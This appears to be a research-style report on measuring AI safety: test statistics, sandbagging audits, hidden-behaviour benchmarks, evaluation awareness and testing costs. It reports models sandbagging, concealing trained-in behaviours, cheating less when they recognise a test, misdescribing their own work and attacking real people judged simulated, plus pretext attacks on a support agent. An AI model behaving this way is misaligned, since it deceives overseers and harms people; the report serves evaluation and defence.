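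Kaur uses the same arithmetic against people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, testing it on 299 prompts keeps the chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight public test suites Kaur examined have at least that many. If it fails on 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight contains. A small clean test is therefore decent evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. For failures that are rare and catastrophic, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

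The rule works only for a run with no failures. If one of the 300 tickets makes the agent leak the file, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. After fixing the bug, the tester has to test the repaired agent on new tickets; she can't just drop the failed ticket and report 299 clean results.

### Related tickets, imperfect graders and retries

Some of the tester's 300 pretexts are probably variations of one another. Suppose she wrote 30 and had a model reword each one ten ways. An agent that turns down "I'm covering for someone in finance" will usually turn down the same excuse in other words, so the tenth rewording adds less information than the first.

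Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of variants per template and *r* is the correlation between their results. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Dividing 300 by 5.5 leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent tests, so the rule of three gives a bound of about 5.5% instead of 1%.

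Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into this formula is only a rough guide, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from template to template. With the same 30 templates and the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 3.4%. Both figures are several times worse than 1%. A perfectly clean run contains no information about *r*, because the correlation shows up only when some tickets fail, so the tester has to assume a value. In the worst case, all ten variants of a template always give the same result, her 300 tickets count as 30, and the bound is 10%. She would do better to write more pretexts and fewer rewordings.

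Sending the same ticket several times shows how consistently the agent handles that ticket, but it doesn't replace testing new tickets. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model, matched the majority of 20 answers for only 92.5% of prompts. Kaur found repeats and new prompts mixed up in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had a harmful response. This gives a failure rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated from the published figures.

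The bound also depends on the grader. If the script that checks for leaks catches only 80% of them, the tester has to divide her bound by 0.8, which raises 1% to 1.25% and 5.5% to about 6.9%. The correction is this small only if the misses are random. A script that checks only for copied files will miss every leak in which the agent pastes salaries into its reply, so the test gives no bound on those leaks.

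Retries increase the risk far more. Suppose each ticket has a 0.5% chance of getting the file out. The agent would still pass 300 independent tests without a leak about 22% of the time. The probability of at least one leak in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^*k*. A script can file 500 tickets overnight, which gives an attacker about a 92% chance of getting the file.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which won't hold if the agent remembers earlier tickets or if some wordings never work. Still, limiting each user to ten tickets a day is a simple defence. Under the formula, it reduces the attacker's chance of success on any one day to about 5%, and a person may notice the pattern before the end of the week. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes a related measure, the number of times a model can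 answer a prompt before it produces something unsafe, as a practical basis for setting usage limits.

### Tickets that an attacker chooses

Every bound so far describes the average failure rate over tickets like the ones in the test, but an attacker's tickets won't be like those. If one wording in a million always gets the file, a random sample of 300 tickets has a 0.03% chance of including it, and even a sample of 30,000 would probably miss it. An attacker who has found that wording will use it every time, so the failure rate for that attacker's tickets will be 100%.

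Kaur makes the point in general form: a clean result on prompts from one source places no upper limit on the failure rate for prompts from another source, unless the tester can justify an assumption that links the two. That assumption is often shaky. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. (The real queries came from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so the benchmarks may resemble attacks better than they resemble ordinary traffic.)

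The support firm needs separate tests for accidental errors and deliberate attacks. It can use a random sample of old tickets to estimate how often the agent will make accidental errors. For deliberate attacks, it gets better evidence from repeated attempts by a tester who adapts to the agent's answers and has already exploited a vulnerability planted in a copy of the agent.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

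Since a bound of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean tests, researchers have looked for ways to learn more from small samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that some harmless answers are more reassuring than others, because one prompt may have had no chance of causing harm while another would have caused it once in 200 tries. They call that chance the prompt's elicitation probability and study how its highest values grow with the number of prompts.

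Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* for each of 100 to 1,000 prompts.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory predicts that these points will lie roughly on a straight line.
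4. Extend the line to a share of, say, one in 90,000, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of 90,000 prompts.

The team generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested the method on Claude models of the time. Forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

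Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, using token probabilities that API customers can't get for the strongest models. In a smaller trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled each prompt 100 to 500 times. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time. The support firm could use this version, but repeating 300 tickets 100 times each takes 30,000 runs, as many as the rule of three requires for a bound of one in 10,000. If all 30,000 were clean, the tester would have no data to fit a line to, since the method needs about ten prompts that sometimes produce a failure. Jones and colleagues also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt.

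Later methods need far fewer samples but have other restrictions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method alters the model's internal activity to create a less safe version, samples harmful answers from that version, and corrects for the change. A firm could do this with a downloadable model but not through an API.

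*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only prompts and responses. A program sends a batch of prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. The method produced estimates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from as few as 200 queries. So far, the team has applied it only to overlong and repetitive output. It also needs a severity score that rises gradually, so it is poorly suited to yes-or-no outcomes such as whether the agent copies a file. The probabilities refer to artificially generated prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

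OpenAI avoids artificial prompts by replaying real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Across four releases and about 1.3 million conversations, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a test made of deliberately difficult prompts. Its estimates of the rates were usually within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, it did not beat the simple guess that nothing would change, and it predicted 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations when the real figure was 35.2. A failure that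 happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

Outsiders can try the same thing with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these chats and came within roughly a factor of three of the real rates on average. They also used the rule of three to calculate that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the failure rate is 0.003%. But in the categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat would therefore be a poor guide for the support firm, which sells an agent. The firm's own old tickets, replayed on practice machines, are much closer to the data OpenAI used.

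### Wording the claim

The firm can now write down what each result entitles it to tell a customer.

| What the tester found | What the firm can write |
|---|---|
| The agent copied the dummy file once, and she confirmed that it arrived | "A user in sales was able to make the agent copy a payroll file." |
| 300 unrelated tickets, no leak | "The agent leaked no file in 300 test tickets. With 95% confidence, it leaks on fewer than 1% of tickets like these, each sent once." |
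| 30 pretexts with ten rewordings each, no leak | "The agent leaked no file in 300 test tickets based on 30 pretexts. Allowing for the similarity between them, we estimate an upper bound of about 5.5%." |
| A campaign against the real agent failed, after the same method had broken the copy with the hole | "A tester who broke a deliberately weakened copy of the agent could not break the real one in two days." |
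| Fable 5.2 solved 15 of 40 intrusion tasks with its classifiers on | "The served model solved at least 15 of our 40 tasks within our token limit. With a larger budget or better tools it might solve more." |
| A forecast from tickets that sometimes fail | "If future tickets resemble these, we expect the worst of 10,000 to succeed about 2% of the time. This forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten or more." |

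Each statement also needs the date, the model and settings, where the tickets came from, how many times the tester sent each one, and how she checked the results. Large companies have set a low standard for an eight-person team to meet. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents on leading models and found only one result reported with exact counts of both failures and tests.

None of these results shows that the agent can't leak payroll files. To claim that, the firm has to remove the agent's access to the payroll server. The claim would then rest on a list of permissions that the firm can read for itself, and the firm could check the list by trying once to open a payroll file with the agent's login.

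## Models that hide abilities or recognise a test

Fable 5.2 failed seven intrusion tasks that no classifier had stopped. The tasks may have been too hard, or the model may have performed below its real ability on some of them, which testers call sandbagging. The firm can't determine which explanation is right by raising the token budget or by attacking a copy of the agent with a planted hole.

### The UK sandbagging game

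Taylor, Black and colleagues at UK AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI tested whether skilled people can catch a sandbagging model (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to say which were sandbagging and on which tests.

The red team hid abilities by password-locking models, which means training them to do badly unless a particular string appears in the input. Adding the string brings the score back up, which proves that the model had the ability. A sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. An honest model could score at most five points below the model it was made from.

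Cedar and Oak were the sandbaggers, both made from Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model. The red team trained Cedar to imitate a much smaller Llama model, including the probabilities it gives each possible next word, so Cedar's errors look like the genuine errors of a weak model. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar gives the right answer (11) with the password. Without it, Cedar gets confused about some chairs in a plausible way and answers eight. Oak underperforms only on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model searches for a hidden string on a practice computer. Its password is a two-space indent in the descriptions of its tools, and it does badly with the usual four spaces.

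To win outright, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that each honest model was. It also had to back every accusation with evidence that the referee scored at least four out of seven for clarity.

| Model | What the red team had made | Confidence that it was sandbagging, after 160 person-hours | After 80 more, with training allowed |
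|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many kinds of task | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switches language | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look bigger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

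In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours, about a working week each for four people. It also had the models' weights, which is far more access than an API customer gets. The team read transcripts, had AI agents compare them with those of a small model known to be honest, and tried a wide range of prompts. It also used simple classifiers called probes to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

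Oak was the only one of the five models the team judged correctly, and partly for the wrong reason. The team was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test (where it wasn't) than on the hacking puzzles (where it was). Its report wrongly concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes had flagged Cedar, but the team didn't trust them because they had also fired on Baobab's double negatives. The team suspected Yew because it expected a bigger model to perform better. The percentages are probably inflated because the rules rewarded strong verdicts.

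In the second phase, the blue team could train the models. It now caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but it abandoned its correct verdict on Oak, so it finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

### Why one demonstration restored the hidden ability

The blue team exposed Cedar with very simple training. They picked a task Cedar had struggled with, took a transcript of a stronger model solving it, and trained Cedar on that single transcript many times. Cedar's scores on the test then rose above the level its password unlocked.

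One worked example can't teach a model graduate-level physics, so it most likely undid a habit of answering like a weaker model and let the model use knowledge still in its weights. After training on one science question, Cedar also scored 17 points higher on the hacking puzzles, which suggests that a single habit was holding it back everywhere. Oak's habit was narrower, and training on other tasks did not improve its hacking score. Taylor and colleagues later found that a demonstration of a hacking puzzle would have raised that score by 35 points, but the blue team had run out of time to try one.

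The method works less well for detecting sandbagging, because models that are not sandbagging also improve. Baobab, one such model, gained ten points on the science test, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train away any underperformance without first trying to prove that it exists.

The support firm can't follow this advice with Fable 5.2, because the remedy changes the model's weights. Some providers have sold fine-tuning for some of their models, so their customers could in principle try the remedy. Pasting the worked example into the prompt is no substitute for fine-tuning. The blue team tried prompts with examples, along with 16 other system prompts, and Cedar improved less than two of the honest models did.

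### How far the game resembles real sandbagging

The experiment's main limit is that people deliberately trained the concealment into the models and tuned it to fool the methods they expected the blue team to use. This fairly represents what a dishonest developer might do, but it is a much less certain guide to a commercial model whose developer wants it to do its best on tests.

Unlike Cedar and Oak, a model that started sandbagging on its own would probably have to work out when to do so and how badly to perform, and its reasoning might reveal the sandbagging. A trial game used two cruder sandbaggers, trained on the answers of a model that had been told to underperform. The blue team caught one of them in only 40 person-hours and accused none of the honest models. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without special training, but they offer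 no strong assurance of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists the possibility that this is wrong as a limitation.

Training may also work less well outside the game than it did in it. Unlike a password-locked model, a model that sandbagged in pursuit of some goal might resist retraining, for instance by performing well only when it detects training. And two sandbaggers made from one Llama model, with one blue team trying to find them, are too small a sample to estimate a detection rate.

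A model can also underperform without scheming. Taylor and colleagues mention shallow attempts to delete a dangerous skill, which may make the model answer badly without removing the skill. This is perhaps the more realistic worry for the support firm. A provider could honestly report that a model can't do something, and an intruder could later happen on a phrasing that restores the ability.

### AuditBench and the case for black-box tools

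Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, got better results from black-box methods, though on a different problem. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising the work of Anthropic researchers while treating everybody else normally. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and combined each approach with two methods of training the model not to confess.

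The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens of its own and then listed ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools. Some of the results were:

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success | Available to a customer of Fable 5.2? |
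|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% | Yes |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that runs ready-made test conversations | 30.9% | Probably |
| Batches of answers whose opening words the tester supplies | 51.6% | No |
| Batches of user messages that the model itself invents | 53.2% | Not through a chat API |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% | Not through a chat API |
| Steering of the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% | No, needs the weights |

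The three best tools were all black-box. The agent caught the model that praised Anthropic researchers by having it write the user's side of a conversation. The model kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. It rarely found the behaviour with plain chat.

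So outsiders can sometimes find what a model hides even when they can't look inside it. But AuditBench doesn't overturn the result of the sandbagging game. An investigator can notice flattery in a model's answers, but a model that sandbags only gives wrong answers, as weak models also do. AuditBench tested the search for hidden behaviour, and its results don't show that the same tools would reveal a hidden ability.

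The gains also depended on how the researchers had made the models. For models trained on documents, having the model continue raw text raised the success rate above 80%, perhaps because those models had learned the behaviour from raw text. For models trained on example conversations, the improvement was modest. It practically vanished when the training against confessions had also penalised confessing. Nine of the 12 added tools then did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these models a commercial model with a secret would resemble.

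The tools at the top of the table also need features the firm doesn't have. Anthropic no longer lets users write the opening of Fable 5.2's answer. The other two tools require sending text outside the usual format of alternating user and assistant messages, which chat APIs normally impose. Sheshadri and colleagues describe plain chat as similar to what most APIs offer, so 35.5% is the figure closest to the firm's position.

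The same three tools beat plain chat only when a second model wrote varied inputs in batches of 20 or 100, because agents left to themselves used the tools too little or too cautiously. The firm could still have a model write varied tickets in the same way, but AuditBench didn't test batches of ordinary chat messages. The closest thing it tested was Petri, whose stock scenarios focused on high-stakes sabotage and so missed several of the milder behaviours. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also do better with plain chat.

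### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* links it to sandbagging because a model that can tell tests from real use may underperform, or behave unusually well, only during tests.

Evaluation awareness has quickly become common. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. A year later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that in one test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes.

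A model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have anyway. Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring whether this awareness affects behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports from the system card that readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity connected the awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives almost no indication of how the choices changed, or by how much, so readers can't correct the safety results for the effect of awareness.

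An outside tester did measure an effect on behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat and added a line at the top of the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

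Models also make the opposite mistake and take real people for part of a test. During a UK AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. If the support agent deletes a folder in the practice network, the firm shouldn't excuse it on the grounds that the agent had probably spotted the test.

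### What hidden reasoning keeps from outsiders

Counting how often a model considers whether it is being tested requires reading its reasoning, and connecting that thought to a choice, as Anthropic did, requires reading its internal activity. The firm gets at most a summary of the reasoning. Even if that summary doesn't mention testing, the firm can't verify whether the agent refused a request for the payroll file because the person works in sales or because a network of a few virtual machines with one temptingly named file looks like a test.

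Seeing a model's full reasoning wouldn't settle the matter either, because models often recognise a test without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) discusses interpretability work in which Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard programming benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Counting only what a model writes about tests will therefore underestimate how often it recognises one.

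The agent's description of its own work is an even poorer guide. At first, peralice took some flagged runs for grading errors because Fable 5.2's description of its solution sounded honest, but the numbers in the description differed from those in its code. The support firm should grade its log of the agent's commands and ignore the agent's account.

### The Evaluation Differential

An outsider who can't see whether a model has recognised a test can still look for a difference in what it does. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this difference the Evaluation Differential. Let P_T be the rate of some behaviour when the task looks like a test, and P_D the rate when the same task looks like ordinary use. Then

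ED = P_T − P_D

A single average score, the more common way to report results, can't reveal this quantity. Suppose one model shows a behaviour in every test-like setting and never in ordinary ones, while another shows it half the time in both. Over an even mix of settings, both average 50%, and averaging more runs won't distinguish them, yet ED is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

Hidden abilities and test recognition undermine some claims more than others. "The agent copied the payroll file" still holds, because the agent did it. A rate such as "fewer than 1% of tickets" holds only for tickets that look like the firm's tests. A claim that some behaviour stays below a limit can be false. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the estimated rate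 in use is 5% + 20% = 25%, which is over the limit even though the model passed the test.

The suppression in that example is invented, but some experimental evidence supports the direction of the effect. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that a model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning.

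peralice's experiment amounts to a rough measurement of the same kind. Adding the line about a benchmark changed the cheating rate by 7 − 34 = −27 points for Fable 5.2 and by −4 for Fable 5.1. It isn't a full measurement of ED, because the version without the line was still an artificial trap. The model might have suspected that one too, in which case the rate in real use could be higher than 34%.

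API access is enough for this kind of comparison. The tester runs the same task in both settings, checks that her grading works identically in each, and then removes suspicious details one at a time to see which matter. She might start by changing machine names like "test-vm-3", or by moving the payroll request so that it is no longer the first ticket of the day. Early versions of *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a set of tests for models that control robots, also presented the hazard first, and the models often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two dull tasks before it.

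Creating a setting that passes for ordinary use is harder. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest asking people to guess which samples come from tests, but concede that a model may detect cues that people miss. If nobody can build a convincing setting, they would leave the differential undetermined and treat the claim as weakened. The support firm has an advantage over most evaluators here because it has a real deployment and real tickets to copy, whereas AISI had to develop a tool to simulate realistic deployments.

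A deployer learns little from two clean results, though. If the agent leaks nothing in 300 test-like tickets and nothing in 300 realistic ones, its leak rate could still be as high as 1% in each setting, by the rule of three. The comparison works best with occasional behaviour, such as skipping a confirmation step or reading a folder the agent didn't need.

### The argument over deeper access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the general case for deeper access before most of this evidence existed. They argued that auditors who see only inputs and outputs can't study a system's parts separately, may draw misleading conclusions from the cases they happen to try, and learn little about why a failure occurs. With access to the weights, auditors could run stronger attacks, fine-tune the model and examine its internal workings,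 while documents about its training would help them decide where to look. They thought providers could give this access securely without handing over the weights.

Apollo Research (2026) adds that a model able to deceive and to recognise a test (evaluation awareness) may appear harmless until somebody deploys it. Apollo also expects the problem to become harder to detect as models improve, since they should get better at concealment.

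Evidence since 2024 has so far supported training access more than access to the model's internals. Training access was decisive in the sandbagging game. The five white-box tools in AuditBench beat plain chat mainly on the models that were easiest to audit, and did slightly worse than plain chat on average on models trained more strictly not to confess.

Defenders of black-box testing reply that safety in use depends on what a system does, which testers can find out by running it. Vishwarupe and colleagues put behavioural evidence first for much the same reason, and because outsiders can collect it. The reply is sound if the tester runs the system in the form that people will use. Alt gave six models harmless instructions in scenes with a hidden danger, such as a request to move a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases when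 asked in chat what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm themselves. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, while the three closed models, including Fable 5.2, showed no measurable increase. A chat window is therefore the wrong place to test an agent, even though the firm's model did no worse when controlling the arm.

The support firm has the strongest case for deeper access when it needs to know what the underlying model can do. With only API access, it can't rule out that Fable 5.2 performed below its ability on the tasks it failed. Another 160 hours of prompting probably wouldn't change that, so the firm has to rely on people who can train the model.

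Tests give more mixed evidence about what the served model will do for a determined user. A successful attack is conclusive, whether or not the model suspected a test. If an attack fails, the firm should check what stopped it, because a refusal by the model itself might depend on whether it suspected a test, while a block by one of Anthropic's classifiers doesn't.

The defenders of black-box testing have the better argument about what the product adds to the model. Sandbagging cannot change the agent's passwords and permissions. How the agent uses them depends on the model, but the firm can run the real product on realistic tickets, which an auditor with only the weights could not do.

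The remaining question is whether the model is still the one the firm tested. Answering it doesn't require knowing the model's full ability, but evaluation awareness can distort the answer. On peralice's task without the extra line, cheating fell from 57% with Fable 5.1 to 34% with Fable 5.2. With the line, it fell from 53% to 7%. A firm whose test prompt happened to mention a benchmark would have concluded that the upgrade had nearly eliminated the cheating.

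## What dangerous-capability testing costs in money, staff and time

The support firm's tester could send the model thousands of single prompts, run the agent repeatedly on her practice network, or pay people to attack the network with the agent's help. The table gives a rough budget for each.

| Level | Tokens or participants | Staff time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 30,000 chat prompts | $480 | 60 hours, $4,500 | about $5,000 |
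| 2. 100 agent tasks, ten runs each | $10,000 | 305 hours, about $22,900 | about $33,000 |
| 3. One-day trial with 44 people | $17,600 | 300 hours, $22,500 | about $40,000 |

The table uses an assumed staff cost of $75 an hour, including overheads, and the token prices of Claude Opus 5.5, for which Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The firm's own model costs twice as much, at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The table excludes the cost of renting machines.

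### Level one: chat prompts

A prompt of 1,000 tokens is about 750 words, and an answer of 500 tokens about 375. Together they cost

1,000 × $4/1,000,000 + 500 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.004 + $0.010 = $0.014

so 30,000 of them cost $420. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, can grade the answers. If it reads 1,500 tokens and writes 100 each time, that adds $60. Anthropic's *Pricing* offers half price on both models for batches of requests that can wait, which would cut the $480 to $240.

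The least certain assumption is the 500 output tokens per answer, because Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers and reasoning counts as output. If reasoning adds 1,500 tokens to every answer, the 30,000 answers cost $1,320 at full price, which the firm can still afford.

Writing distinct prompts costs far more than having a model reword existing ones. In the 60 hours of staff time, the tester can write 300 pretexts at ten minutes each and check 600 grades at a minute each. A model then rewords each pretext 100 ways, giving her 30,000 prompts. In the worst case, the rewordings add no evidence beyond the original 300 pretexts, and a run with no failures puts an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate instead of 0.01%. Writing 30,000 separate pretexts by hand at the same pace would take her 5,000 hours and cost $375,000.

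Published tests can be much smaller than this. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) sent each of the 20 models 250 prompts, 25 for each of ten safety policies. All 5,000 answers would cost $70 at 1.4 cents each. But a model that passes all 25 prompts for a policy could still fail on up to 11% of similar prompts.

Another drawback of level one for the support firm is that it tests what the model writes, not what the agent does. It is a cheap way to measure how often the classifiers block ordinary requests, but the firm should spend most of its money on level two.

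### Level two: agent runs

An agent run costs more than a chat because each request carries the whole conversation so far. Suppose the first request has 5,000 tokens, each of 30 steps adds 2,000, and the model writes 700 tokens per step. The conversation ends up at about 63,000 tokens, but the firm pays for

30 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 1,020,000

input tokens. With the output, this comes to $4.50 on Opus 5.5 and $9 on Fable 5.2. Caching, in which the API stores the earlier part of a conversation and rereads it at a discount, brings either figure below $2. The $10 a run in the table is therefore generous for an ordinary ticket.

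Testing a model on a long intrusion may require a very high token limit. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per task. On Opus 5.5, that many input tokens would cost $10 if all of them were read from cache and $200 if none were. A thousand such runs could cost from $10,000 to $200,000, so testers have to choose a token limit before they can set a budget.

For comparison with the $10, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the costs of published benchmarks. The last column gives the cost per task.

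| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5–$1,610 | $0.02–$5.37 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing the results of 45 papers | $2–$510 | $0.04–$11 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4–$1,600 | $0.08–$32 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 | $73 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers from scratch | about $9,500 | $475 |

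The range within each row comes from differences in model, token budget and scaffolding. One group ran identical tasks with different agent set-ups and found that the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest. Spending more doesn't reliably improve results. On Online Mind2Web, one agent solved 40% of the tasks for $1,577, while another solved 42% for $171.

The same article puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that compares agents on nine benchmarks, at about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. Running everything eight times would raise the cost to about $320,000. Repeats are worth paying for because an agent's results vary between runs. On one customer-service benchmark, success fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight of eight runs.

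A tester looking for dangerous capabilities has reason to repeat each test, because an intruder needs only one success. If the agent can carry out a harmful task one time in ten, the tester will probably miss it in a single run but has about a 65% chance of seeing it in ten runs.

A tester could save money by running fewer tasks. Researchers have cut the cost of ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks 100- to 200-fold while barely changing how models rank. They have cut the cost of agent benchmarks only 2- to 3.5-fold, by keeping the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. This method suits ranking agents, but it would discard the tasks that no model has solved yet, and the tester most needs to see a first success on one of those.

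Her own time costs more than the tokens. The estimate of 305 hours includes two hours to write and debug each task, 80 hours to build the practice network, and 25 hours to read 100 logs. She can't skip the logs, because on two of the Princeton benchmarks, errors in the test environment occurred in about 40% of runs, and an agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline tasks. Level two takes one of the firm's eight employees about eight weeks.

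### Level three: a trial with people

Neither prompts nor agent runs measure uplift. That takes a comparison between people who have the model and people who don't.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training and a stocked laboratory, but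 no protocols. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.6). The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

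The trial's result is decent evidence against a very large effect of AI on beginners in mid-2025, but weak evidence about a moderate one. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and the models in the trial are more than a year old.

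The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and took part in the study. That cost falls between METR's figures for two leading biology question sets, about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A question set can be rerun on each new model, but METR notes that models tend to beat most such sets within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model costs little once the participants are in place.

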